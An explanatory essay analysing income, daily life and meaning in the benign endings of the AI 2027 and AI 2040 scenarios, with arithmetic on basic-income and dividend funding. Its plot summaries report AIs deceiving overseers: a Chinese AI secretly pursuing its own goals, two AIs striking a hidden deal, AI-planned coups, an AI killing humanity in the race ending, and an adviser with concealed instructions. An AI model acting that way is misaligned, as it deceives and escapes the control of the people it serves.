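# Human daily life, income and meaning in benign superintelligence scenario endings

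## Which AI scenarios end well for people?

A scenario forecast is a step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might develop, written to make claims about the future concrete enough to dispute. It follows one line of events, with months and numbers that readers can check afterwards. Governments have long used sets of several scenarios for planning instead. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science, the British government's science office, picked six factors that it considered both influential and uncertain, then combined them in different ways to produce five contrasting futures for policymakers.

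Some AI scenarios end with machines wiping out humanity. Others have a benign ending, in which humans survive, very capable AI does not turn on them, and most people are materially well off. By then there is usually superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and machines do nearly all the work. This raises the questions of what people do all day, where their money comes from, and whether they still have a say in anything. A benign ending may not be a good one, because people could live in comfortable dependence, where they are very well provided for but produce nothing of what they live on and have no control over whoever provides it.

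Two scenarios are detailed enough to use here. Both come from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

### AI 2027 and its slowdown ending

The group published the earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as each uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The five authors wrote the period from the present day to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (war games in which players act out the main parties) and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the result to make it readable.

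The storyline splits in late 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going, and the story ends with an AI takeover in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company backtracks and prioritizes alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

These two branches don't carry equal weight as evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first and say they weren't trying to reach any particular outcome. They added the slowdown branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way things could go from roughly the same start. In the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario, they admit that this was harder because they were trying to steer a difficult situation toward a good result. The slowdown ending is therefore the most plausible route they could find to an outcome they had already chosen.

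In the slowdown ending, the US government merges the leading American AI companies into OpenBrain at the end of 2027, under an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The merged project returns to an older base model and builds Safer-1, which reasons in ordinary English so that researchers can read its thoughts, see which intended goals it failed to adopt, and train a better successor. By April 2028 the project has built Safer-4, which is superintelligent. China's own model, DeepCent-2, is secretly working for itself. In July the two AIs make a deal without the knowledge of China's leaders and present it as a peace treaty, which both countries enforce by replacing their AI chips with ones that run only treaty-abiding systems. The public is relieved, and the Vice President easily wins the November election. In 2029 robots, fusion power and cures for many diseases arrive, and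 foreign aid and universal basic income (UBI, a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test) end poverty even in developing countries. Around 2030 a bloodless coup, which the AIs have planned for years, brings down the Chinese government. Countries join a world government under obvious American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

That ending is benign by the definition above, even though DeepCent-2 has no regard for people and considers the Chinese population an impediment. It leaves Earth alone because Safer-4 is stronger and has conceded it a share of the resources in space. Still, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the long run in this branch to turn out very well for most people, compared with what those people expected of life in 2025. But Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means "Canaan,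 the end of the world or total dictatorship?", calls both endings grim, because even if people don't lose control to the machines, a handful of executives and politicians end up with more power than anyone in history.

The story also depends on luck. Within about two months researchers get from a misaligned model to an aligned one, and every later model stays aligned, even though by Safer-4 the AIs have written most of the tests and most of the safety argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their technical assumptions are optimistic and describe the whole ending as muddling through.

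A less noticed weakness is that nearly everything in the slowdown ending about how people live falls in 2028 or later. By the team's own account, the forecast up to 2026 rests mostly on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and it becomes much shakier from 2027, when AI starts to accelerate AI research. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs. That record is a reason to take the early chapters seriously, but it is very little evidence of how people would take to a basic income in 2029. The dates are also uncertain. At publication, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

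### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who had co-written *AI 2027*, wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Their summary of *AI 2027*, and perhaps their view of it, had darkened. On the new scenario's front page, they describe it as a prediction of either extinction or irreversible concentration of power. But according to an appendix to the 2025 text, it is plausible that the Oversight Committee eventually gives up its power and also plausible that it never does.

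Plan A is what they think should happen instead. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox describe it as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development rather than a breakneck race. The slower pace is meant to leave time to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

In the outline on the scenario's front page, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The AI Futures Project writes in its launch post that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The most useful account of the plot in between is Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author this time, and he stresses that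 the opinions in the post are his own.

In his telling neither country trusts the other, so they jointly control the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and everyone in the world can use the resulting systems. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human geniuses. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese trade-press summary, dates this pause to 2035–2039. The AIs stay inside guarded data centres, where billions of them work on alignment and most other problems. AIs at this level can take most white-collar jobs, and each citizen receives a dividend from the proceeds. Around 2040, when people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say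 over such things as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this last date is only for narrative flow, and that people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they need that long to be certain.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligence comes first, and life rapidly becomes comfortable a year or so later. In Plan A of AI 2040, most people live on machine-made wealth for years while the AIs are no better than brilliant humans and are kept under guard. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is possible can dismiss the comfortable world of AI 2027, but the one in AI 2040 needs only very large numbers of machines about as good as the best human experts.

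Plan A also depends on political luck. Alexander openly stipulates that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. Semafor's column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. A reader commenting under the launch post asked why a government that had come to fear the AI companies wouldn't take them over. The question matters because nationalisation would change who owns the machines and therefore who pays everyone else.

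The team says that the scenario is not its best guess about the future. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's column, reports the team's own odds as 3 to 15 percent. That figure is second-hand and probably best read as "unlikely".

### A forecast, a recommendation and the word "success"

AI 2027 does not present its endings as successes. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. In the notes, the AI Futures Project hopes that none of it comes to pass. A closing appendix repeats the warning for the slowdown ending, which the team does not regard as a plan to aim for. If people in that ending drift through their days on a basic income, this reflects what the team thought likely and shouldn't be read as approval.

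In the same appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humanity could "successfully muddle through", given luck and virtuous people winning the power struggles. Success here seems to mean little more than surviving the transition with something still to hope for. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be aiming for something of this kind, so the ending can be read partly as a description of the companies' plan. They invite the companies to describe their goals in similar detail.

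AI 2040 is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project calls it primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. More precisely, the team says it recommends carrying out Plan A and predicts what would happen if governments did so. Everything about how people live in the 2030s is part of the prediction. The team recommends an international deal mainly to avoid extinction and dictatorship, and predicts that a world with little need for human labour would come with it. But it also calls the plan a positive vision that leads to a flourishing future. Someone who urges a policy while describing its results has accepted those results, at least as a tradeoff, so the team is answerable for life under Plan A in a way it never was for life in the slowdown ending.

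They say they argue through a story because they think most policy proposals fail "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, plausible account of the proposal succeeding and noting the difficulties and side effects that emerge. In *Plan A*, a post from the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) asks for many more such scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive, and claims that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. By this standard, an unattractive detail about life in the 2030s is to the authors' credit, because they found a drawback and kept it in the story.

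The attractive details in AI 2040 are more of a problem, because the scenario is a recommendation and also has to persuade. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved the material on how to auction off galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement, for fear that policymakers in Washington would find it too weird. Alexander calls the prosperous middle of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy". A cheerful passage in AI 2040 therefore deserves a little more suspicion than one in AI 2027, and where the main text omits something, the team may have thought about it at length and left it out to avoid alarming readers.

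## Where does people's income come from?

By the time life becomes comfortable in these scenarios, machines do most of the work, so most people can't live on wages. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the government taxes the AI companies and pays people from the proceeds. In AI 2040, the government sells the companies permission to expand.

### Taxing the boom in AI 2027

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance in 2027, and Congress later passes a few payments for displaced workers, much like the COVID payments. When the President announces superhuman AI in May 2028, both parties promise a basic income, but only to people who lose their jobs. By October, tax revenue is growing as fast as GDP, and politicians who take advice from the AI Safer-4 become unusually generous. In 2029 some people hold makeshift government jobs and others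 live on a generous basic income. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the country to a poor state with giant oil fields, because almost all government revenue will soon come from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps from nationalising them.

The main text gives no amount for this income and no tax rate, so the figures here come from other sources. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an estimate of $3.1 trillion a year for paying every American adult $1,000 a month. That is about 11 percent of US GDP, which was $29.35 trillion in late 2024. The paper also cites government auditors who put the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits at 13 to 16 percent. At the midpoint of that range, companies would need taxable profits of more than $21 trillion, nearly three quarters of GDP, for the tax to cover the payments. The government would also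 be losing the taxes it now collects on pay, as *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) points out.

Growth could solve this. In AI 2027, economic growth speeds up about thirtyfold within a few years, so an economy that used to double about every twenty years would double roughly every eight months. After two years at that rate, GDP would be eight or nine times larger. If corporate profits stayed near a tenth of GDP, today's tax rates would then just about pay for the $1,000 a month. A "generous" income would need higher rates or more growth.

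But governments collect taxes in dollars, and dollars may be a poor measure of this kind of growth. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarises work that found the AI sector appears to grow slowly in conventional statistics while its underlying capacity more than doubles every year. The researchers warn that a finance ministry relying on those statistics could be unprepared for a collapse in revenue from taxes on labour. If prices fall as fast as output rises, tax receipts in dollars stay flat, though each dollar buys more. In the slowdown ending, receipts keep up with GDP and this problem doesn't arise.

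### Selling permission to automate in AI 2040

AI 2040 has a more definite mechanism. Governments limit how many new AI chips and robots companies may put to work. Companies want more than the limit allows, because an extra chip earns far more than it costs to make. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments therefore auction permits for the scarce capacity and spend the proceeds on a citizen's dividend. A Benzinga news report, *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, quotes the scenario as giving American adults the "majority of compute and robot permit fees".

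If the bidding is competitive, the price of a permit should rise to roughly the extra profit that the chip or robot will bring in. Most of that profit then goes to the public, and the tax authorities don't have to work out what each company really earned.

The limit that slows AI down for safety also creates the revenue, so decisions about safety would affect everyone's income. Without the limit, permits would be worth nothing and the dividend would need another source. The dividend rises with the amount of computing power, so voters who live on it may want governments to loosen the limit faster than is safe. But they may tolerate a tight limit if scarcity raises permit prices enough.

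The first payments require a plausible amount of AI labour. According to Benzinga, companies in the scenario are running 60 million AI agents around the clock by 2033, each at 20 times human speed. Together they work as many hours as about five billion people with 40-hour weeks. The initial dividend of $45,000 for each American adult, which Benzinga also reports, would cost about $2,300 a year per full-time human equivalent. Sixty million agents is also within the range of an October 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, although not necessarily at 20 times human speed.

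### Does the dividend add up?

Published accounts of the dividend disagree. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that it starts in 2033 at $25,000 per person and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. Benzinga has it starting a year earlier at $45,000, then reaching $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Multiplying Alexander's figures by about 340 million Americans, and Benzinga's by about 260 million adults, gives these yearly totals:

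| Account and year | Payment per recipient | Total | Multiple of 2024 US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, 2033 | $25,000 | $8.5 trillion | 0.3 |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2035 | $1.6 million | $544 trillion | 19 |
| Benzinga, 2032 | $45,000 | $11.7 trillion | 0.4 |
| Benzinga, 2035 | $1 million | $260 trillion | 9 |
| Benzinga, 2040 | $10 million | $2,600 trillion | 89 |

Alexander's figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. The payment grows 64-fold in two years, doubling every four months. He describes double-digit and even triple-digit yearly GDP growth, but at 100 percent a year the economy grows only fourfold in two years, which leaves a 16-fold difference unexplained.

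The public could take a larger share of output, but for the dividend's share of GDP to rise 16-fold without passing 100 percent, it would have to start at about 6 percent or less. The first year's dividend costs $8.5 trillion, so GDP in 2033 would have to be at least $136 trillion, more than four times its 2024 level. At that minimum, the dividend would take all of GDP by 2035, leaving nothing to build the next year's chips and robots.

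The tie to computing power could explain more. If the payment is a share of the country's computing power, it grows with the number of chips and with what each chip can do, so it can easily grow faster than GDP. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, someone who received the same $25,000 in 2033 and 2035 and spent it all on AI services would get over $4 million worth in 2035, measured at 2033 prices. That is more than the $1.6 million figure.

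Real GDP growth already accounts for falling prices, so deflation explains none of the gap if the dividend and GDP use the same price index. It helps explain the gap only if the dividend's index gives more weight to things that machines make cheaply. The $1.6 million would then buy a great deal of tutoring, medical advice or software, but much less land. A recipient couldn't count on it to buy a house that costs $1.6 million today.

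Benzinga's figures fit the plan better. Between 2032 and 2035 the payment grows 22-fold, while an economy that doubles every year grows eightfold, so the dividend's share of GDP has to nearly triple. It could go from 20 percent to 55 percent if GDP in 2032 were already twice its 2024 level. That would be a remarkable amount of redistribution, but it is arithmetically possible, and AI is supposed to account for 85 percent of labour by 2035. From 2032 to 2040 the payment grows 222-fold, slightly slower than doubling every year.

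This also roughly matches the scenario's own growth figure. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which, allowing for an obvious typo, world GDP and average real wealth both rise about 200-fold during the 2030s. If American GDP rose 200-fold from its 2024 level, the $10 million dividend would take about 44 percent of it. Benzinga's numbers are therefore probably closer to the published scenario. Alexander saw earlier drafts, and his numbers may come from one of them or from a different price adjustment.

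The growth is much more doubtful than how it would be divided. RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth, and RAND describes its results as an upper bound on the economic gains. Adding 3.8 points to ordinary growth of about 2 percent would bring US GDP to roughly $210,000 per adult in 2035. On those numbers, a dividend of $1 million would be impossible, while one of $12,000 or even $25,000 would depend on how much the government is willing to tax.

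### A formula for when AI can pay for a basic income

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a formula for how productive AI must become before its profits can pay for a basic income without additional taxes or new jobs. He describes it as the first exact one.

His model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Machines do a fixed fraction of them and people do the rest, permanently. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one kind holds back output even when another kind becomes very cheap. Households save a constant share of output. The government receives part of the income from AI capital, through either taxes or ownership, and part of that income goes on running costs. The budget balances when

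$$\frac{B}{Y}=\Theta(1-c)\,R$$

Here *B/Y* is the cost of the basic income as a share of GDP, *Θ* is the public's share of income from AI capital, *c* is the fraction lost to costs such as computing, oversight and alignment work, and *R* is the share of GDP that goes to owners of capital. In Nayebi's model *R* rises with *γ*, the productivity of AI relative to the automation that came before it. Solving for *γ* gives the lowest value that can support the payment:

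$$\gamma^{*}=\left(\frac{B/Y}{\Theta(1-c)\,\bar{\alpha}^{\,1-\rho}A^{\rho}\,\bar{\kappa}^{\,\rho}}\right)^{\sigma}$$

The remaining symbols describe the economy:

- *ᾱ* is the fraction of tasks that machines do.
- *A* is general productivity.
- *κ̄* is the long-run ratio of capital to yearly output. It equals *s*/(*e*^*g* − 1 + *δ*), where *s* is the saving rate, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out.
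- *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *ρ* equals (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, which is negative here.

Nayebi sets the basic income at 11 percent of GDP and the public share at 14.5 percent, from the corporate tax estimates above. He assumes running costs of 60 percent, based on an outside estimate of OpenAI's profit margins, and that machines do 42 percent of tasks. The threshold is then five to six times the productivity of pre-AI automation. If AI matches pre-AI automation in 2025 and its productivity doubles every year, it crosses the threshold around 2028. Doubling every five years moves the date to 2038, and doubling every ten years to 2052.

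The headline result can't be right. With Nayebi's numbers, the public receives 14.5 percent of the 40 percent left after costs, or 5.8 percent of capital income. For that to equal 11 percent of GDP, capital income would have to be about 190 percent of GDP, and it can't exceed 100 percent. The error arises because the formula holds the ratio of capital to output fixed however productive AI becomes. As a result, capital's share of GDP in the formula passes 100 percent when *γ* is a little above 3.5, well before the supposed threshold.

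Another problem is that a higher *γ* lowers total output when capital and labour stay the same, because Nayebi uses *γ* to multiply the weight of the automated tasks in the economy and *ρ* is negative. He chose this because the more natural approach, multiplying the capital itself, makes the boost shrink towards zero. But that shrinkage is an important economic possibility. If people must still do over half of all tasks, cheaper machine work can take a smaller share of spending, while human work takes a larger one. Better AI would then leave less profit to redistribute, although workers would also need the basic income less.

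Other economists expect nearly all income to go to capital. Restrepo's chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume studies an economy in which computing power keeps expanding until machines can do all the work that would otherwise hold back growth. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, and wages settle at what it would cost to do the same work with computing power. The economy in both benign endings is close to this one.

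In such an economy, the first of Nayebi's equations is still a good guide. If all income goes to capital and costs take 60 percent, a public share of 14.5 percent pays for about $6,600 per adult a year, and $12,000 requires a share of at least 27.5 percent. Nayebi finds that raising the public share to a third would lower his AI capability threshold to about 3. That result is at least arithmetically possible, since it requires capital income of around 83 percent of GDP. On these assumptions, the public's share matters more than further improvements to an already very capable AI.

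Nayebi also finds that competition makes a basic income harder to fund. A monopoly earns large profits that can be taxed, and most of that revenue is lost as the market moves from one firm to a handful. Permit auctions largely avoid this problem in AI 2040, where dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, because companies bid their expected profits for the right to use scarce chips. Profit-shifting is a more serious problem for a tax. Nayebi notes that owners may keep or hide some of what the public is due. If half of it goes uncollected, then under his formula, AI must be nearly 60 percent more productive.

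### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Real proposals are much smaller than the AI 2040 dividend, and several would start only once there is proof that AI has changed the economy. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analyse the federal budget under different combinations of faster growth, inequality, job loss and a higher capital share. Because nobody knows which combination will occur, they especially value policies that would work under many of them.

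Mills tries to meet that need with a trigger. Congress would pass the law now, but a tax on corporate equity would begin only when an index of job disruption crossed a set level. He expands on a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Alex Bores, a Democratic congressional candidate in New York, also presented his "AI dividend" as a response to possible large job losses, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). A trigger makes a law easier to pass because nobody has to pay yet, but it also gives companies a strong reason to dispute the index and argue that the job losses had some other cause.

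OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint includes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the AI economy, along with taxes related to automated labour. Such a stake is a step towards universal basic capital, which gives each person ownership of productive assets instead of, or as well as, cash. Shares also give people a legal claim, which benefits set by a yearly vote do not.

A public wealth fund would be too small to replace wages in the next few years. Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI offered the Trump administration a 5 percent stake in the company. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by early 2028. Five percent of that is $500 billion, or about $1,900 per American adult, which at a 4 percent return would pay each adult less than $80 a year. To pay each adult $12,000 a year at the same return, a fund would need around $78 trillion. That is more than the value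 of all private buildings, equipment and other fixed assets in the United States at the end of 2023, which was $68 trillion according to an official figure cited by Nayebi. A fund still makes sense if the government buys in before AI companies become enormously valuable.

Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, suggests charging large AI data centres a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity, plus a share of any windfall profits. The electricity fee would be easy to collect but would raise very little. At $5 per megawatt-hour, 100 gigawatts of data centres running all year would bring in $4.4 billion, or $17 per American adult. Nearly all the money would have to come from the windfall share, so it would depend on whether the companies made those profits and handed over the share.

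Elon Musk has made the most ambitious public proposal, a "universal high income" paid through regular federal cheques. Semafor reports the usual objection that even an ordinary basic income would be costly, which is true in today's economy but would largely stop being a problem with the growth in either scenario. Musk's slogan doesn't specify who would own the machines or how much the government would take from them.

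Alaska is the usual precedent. Lester (2025), in *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*, recounts how Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1976 that put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and related income into a permanent fund. The amendment specified the deposits, and equal payments to residents came later. Alaska is a good model for a state that already owns a valuable resource, such as oil. The AI companies' chips and models are private property, so the government would first have to tax, buy, seize or restrict them. AI 2040's permits are the closest match, because the state controls something scarce from the start.

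### Citizens or everyone?

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee asks in March 2028 whether the leading AI should serve all humans or just Americans, but mostly avoids answering. AI 2027 doesn't explain which governments pay for the basic income and aid that end poverty abroad, but countries without AI companies would have little to tax. Their people seem to depend on aid that another country's voters or Oversight Committee could stop.

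In AI 2040, according to Benzinga, the United States initially pays an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults in the rest of the world, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is excluded because it is having a similar boom. The first year's foreign payments would cost $4.8 trillion, a sixth of America's 2024 GDP and far more generous than any foreign aid today. Yet an American adult starts with about 38 times as much as a foreign one and has 100 times as much by 2035. The foreign share of total payments falls from 29 percent to 13 percent over the same period.

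Other countries follow the rules of the deal in exchange for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that including them isn't strictly necessary and calls it a "nice gesture". The payments abroad therefore depend more on goodwill than on bargaining power. The scenario's footnote gives an average, and mean wealth can rise 200-fold while most people get far less than the mean. A dividend of $1 million would also make American citizenship extremely valuable, and the United States would have to decide what to do about immigrants who live there without it.

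Some proposals start from the idea that everyone has a claim to income from AI. Vincent argues that capable AI systems draw on a commons of data that all of humanity has built. Companies would pay more for more capable systems, which are assumed to use more of the commons, and could pay less by showing that they used licensed data. The money would go to national funds or, ideally, to a single international one. If the commons belongs to humanity, it is hard to see why a Kenyan whose writing helped train a model should get less than a Californian.

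The Windfall Trust, an organisation working on how to share AI wealth, has considered a worldwide payment. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system if AI wealth becomes highly concentrated, and urges people to start planning it now. The case for paying everyone is strong, because AI could take away people's wages in countries that collect none of the tax revenue from it. But a few governments control the AI companies and chips, and they would have to send much of the revenue to people who can't vote for them. A modest global payment seems achievable if those governments become very rich, though paying everyone in the world the same amount would require them to accept that their own citizens have no special claim on the money.

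## What daily life do AI 2027 and AI 2040 show?

Most people in these two futures have an income but are not needed for any job. AI 2027 describes their lives in one short chapter set in 2029. Kokotajlo described life in AI 2040's mid-2030s in an interview less than three weeks after the scenario's launch.

### 2029 in the slowdown ending

The chapter begins when Safer-4 is about a year old. Robots are commonplace, cities are clean and safe, and many diseases have cures. By autumn 2028, new medicines were already arriving every week because superintelligent AIs were helping the drug regulator. The only individual in the chapter is the investor Peter Thiel, who gets a flying car after years of complaining about the lack of them.

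In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, many people give in to consumerism and are "happy enough", although the team also worries about an "opium haze" of luxuries and entertainment. Others turn to religion or to hippie-style ideas that reject consumerism. The rest "find their own solutions". The chapter gives no proportions beyond "many" and "others", so the last group could easily be the largest. It would include people who spend 2029 bringing up children, nursing a parent or learning the cello, but the chapter gives no further detail about their lives.

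The government looks after the economic side of the change very closely. In October 2028, the AIs working for it handle job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. With the rest of life, it mostly leaves people to manage on their own. A note to the chapter gives examples of questions that people must decide collectively, or that the government decides for them anyway:

- who owns the resources in space
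- what rights or welfare standards digital minds should have
- whether people may "upload" their brains and make any number of copies of themselves
- whether people may use AI for persuasion, for instance to convert their neighbours or to make sure that their children never lose their faith
- what information, if any, the government may keep secret indefinitely

At least two of these questions would affect ordinary households. If people can copy themselves freely, a payment to every person stops working, because anyone could multiply their income by making copies. The government would have to decide whether a copy counts as a person. The question about persuasion is closer to the present. Children have always been able to grow out of the beliefs their parents try to pass on, but a parent with a superintelligent persuader might be able to prevent that permanently. Even a government that doesn't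 interfere in how people spend their free time might have to decide whether to allow this.

### The adviser on the phone

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the "saving grace" for most people in 2029 is a superintelligent adviser on their smartphone. People can always ask it about their life plans, and it does its best to answer honestly, except on certain topics, which the chapter doesn't list.

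A 50-year-old accountant whose profession has just disappeared could ask an AI adviser whether to move nearer to her daughter, whether to stay married, or what she might enjoy learning. She would get better advice than any therapist or careers office could give her, and at any hour. But an adviser can only recommend options that exist, and machines will soon do nearly every job she could retrain for. She may have an excellent plan for her time and still feel that nobody needs her to carry it out.

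People in the chapter consult the adviser, but nobody treats it as a friend. This is odd, because an earlier note by Kokotajlo and Lifland describes 2027 news reports of people falling in love with AIs. Two years later, the machines are far more capable and most people have much more free time. An adviser that is always available, never gets bored and knows someone's whole situation would probably become a daily companion for many of its users, even if nobody designed it to be one. Some of them would then stop asking friends and relatives for advice, and asking for advice is one of the ways people stay close.

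The promise of honesty also deserves some doubt. When OpenBrain releases its first superhuman AI to the public in May 2028, the AI has instructions, unknown to users, to improve public feeling about AI. The 2029 chapter doesn't indicate whether the adviser still has these instructions.

### The same comforts in the race ending

In AI 2027, someone living in 2029 would have trouble telling from her daily life whether she was in the race ending or the slowdown ending. The race ending has an "incredibly luxurious" basic income and cures for most diseases, while the slowdown ending has a "generous" basic income and cures for many. In the race ending, poverty is over and the world is unusually stable. People who are still scared or unhappy can post angry messages that change nothing or enjoy astonishing new forms of entertainment, and most choose the entertainment. In mid-2030, the AI in the race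 ending kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The slowdown ending offers a wider choice of how to live, since some people find religion or join communes, which nobody in the race ending seems to do. Otherwise, people in the race ending are, if anything, slightly better off until the last few hours before the AI kills them. Comfort in 2029 is therefore very weak evidence that things have gone well, because an AI that wanted people to stay calm while it gained strength would also have good reason to provide cures and excellent films.

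### 2036 under Plan A

In a podcast interview recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo describes life under Plan A in 2036 and 2037. By then, people have received the citizen's dividend for three or four years, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. AIs and robots produce goods and services so cheaply that everyone feels far wealthier than a decade earlier. Large numbers of robots have built new apartment buildings, and anyone who wants a nice home can have one.

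Kokotajlo is more definite about housing here than AI 2027 is, where the only homes mentioned are Manhattan penthouses that most people can't afford. The two pictures are compatible. Robots can build any number of apartments, but many will have to be somewhere new. Robots can't do much for a person who wants to stay on the street where her friends live, and she may be bidding against neighbours whose dividends have grown as fast as hers.

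Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, adds a cure for cancer by 2035 and, again, probably flying cars. He also describes the United States, China and other countries confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which they all monitor, to prevent an arms race and the misuse of dangerous technology. He notes as a bonus that nobody will have a 200-storey factory in their backyard. An ordinary town might therefore look familiar, even with an economy that roughly doubles every year.

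Kokotajlo is much less sure how people would get along with each other, and he says social change is hard to predict. He expects massive disruption, both good and bad. Today's political factions would be destroyed and rebuilt, and people in 2037 would be fighting about very different things. Many ideologies might fade and be replaced by new ones that respond to the ideas of the time, many of which AIs would have discovered. He compares this to the Industrial and Scientific Revolutions, which changed people's religion and politics as well as their wealth.

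Rodriguez asks whether people could keep up. If society changed at the speed of AIs that think 100 times faster than humans, every calendar year would bring a century of social change. Kokotajlo rejects this figure because people would still think at their usual speed, which would slow social progress. But they would also be talking all day to very fast AI assistants, in a world with more AIs than people, so he expects a pace somewhere in between, which is a wide range. Even at a tenth of the AIs' speed, a child who started school in 2033 would go through 70 years of social change by 2040, like starting school in 1956 and finishing in 2026.

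Those assistants do much the same job as the adviser in AI 2027, but people can choose between them. Companies in several countries sell roughly equivalent AIs, and regulators require them to disclose what they put into their AIs. Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredient list on food. Competition should protect people against an assistant that secretly works for a government or a single company. It's less clear that competition would protect them against one that is too pleasant, because a company competing for users has a strong incentive to make an assistant that people don't want to stop talking to. Disclosure may not prevent this either, since shoppers buy plenty of sugary food with accurate labels.

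Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the interview, write that the upheaval could be "bewildering and scary" but might be good, depending on policy. They point out that this is the slow option. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, the next 20 years would bring a change on the scale of the internet.

### How much of AI 2027 is about ordinary life?

AI 2027 and AI 2040 show very little of daily life. The slowdown branch of AI 2027 has about 5,060 words, excluding headings, notes and appendices. Its 2029 chapter has 380 words, or 7.5 percent of the total. Its 2030 chapter has about 170, nearly all about China, the world government and space.

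Even in the 2029 chapter, only about 150 words, or 3 percent of the branch, describe how people live. This count includes every sentence on living conditions, basic income, goods that people can't get, ways of life and the adviser. The two sentences on consumerism, religion and the alternatives total 23 words, and the description of the adviser is 36 words long. The rest of the chapter covers topics such as the stock market, tax revenue, surveillance and whether humanity should let an AI guide it. By comparison, the July 2028 chapter, in which two AIs divide up the resources of space and draft a treaty to cover the division, has more than 500 words.

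The table below records how fully the 2029 and 2030 chapters and their notes cover a fixed list of subjects. "Shown" means that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe what people do and how it turns out for them. "Mentioned" means that the subject comes up, but they don't describe both.

| Part of life | Coverage | What there is |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Missing | Nothing on couples, relatives or households |
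| Children | Mentioned | One question in a note, about parents who use AI to keep their children in the faith |
| School | Missing | Nothing |
| Friendship | Missing | Nothing |
| Health | Mentioned | Cures for many diseases, but no patients |
| Home | Mentioned | Clean, safe cities and unaffordable penthouses |
| Leisure | Shown | Consumerism, which leaves many people "happy enough" |
| Faith | Mentioned | Some people turn to religion |
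| Ageing and death | Missing | Nothing direct, though a note raises the uploading of brains |
| Life outside the US | Mentioned | An end to poverty in developing countries; protests and then elections in China |

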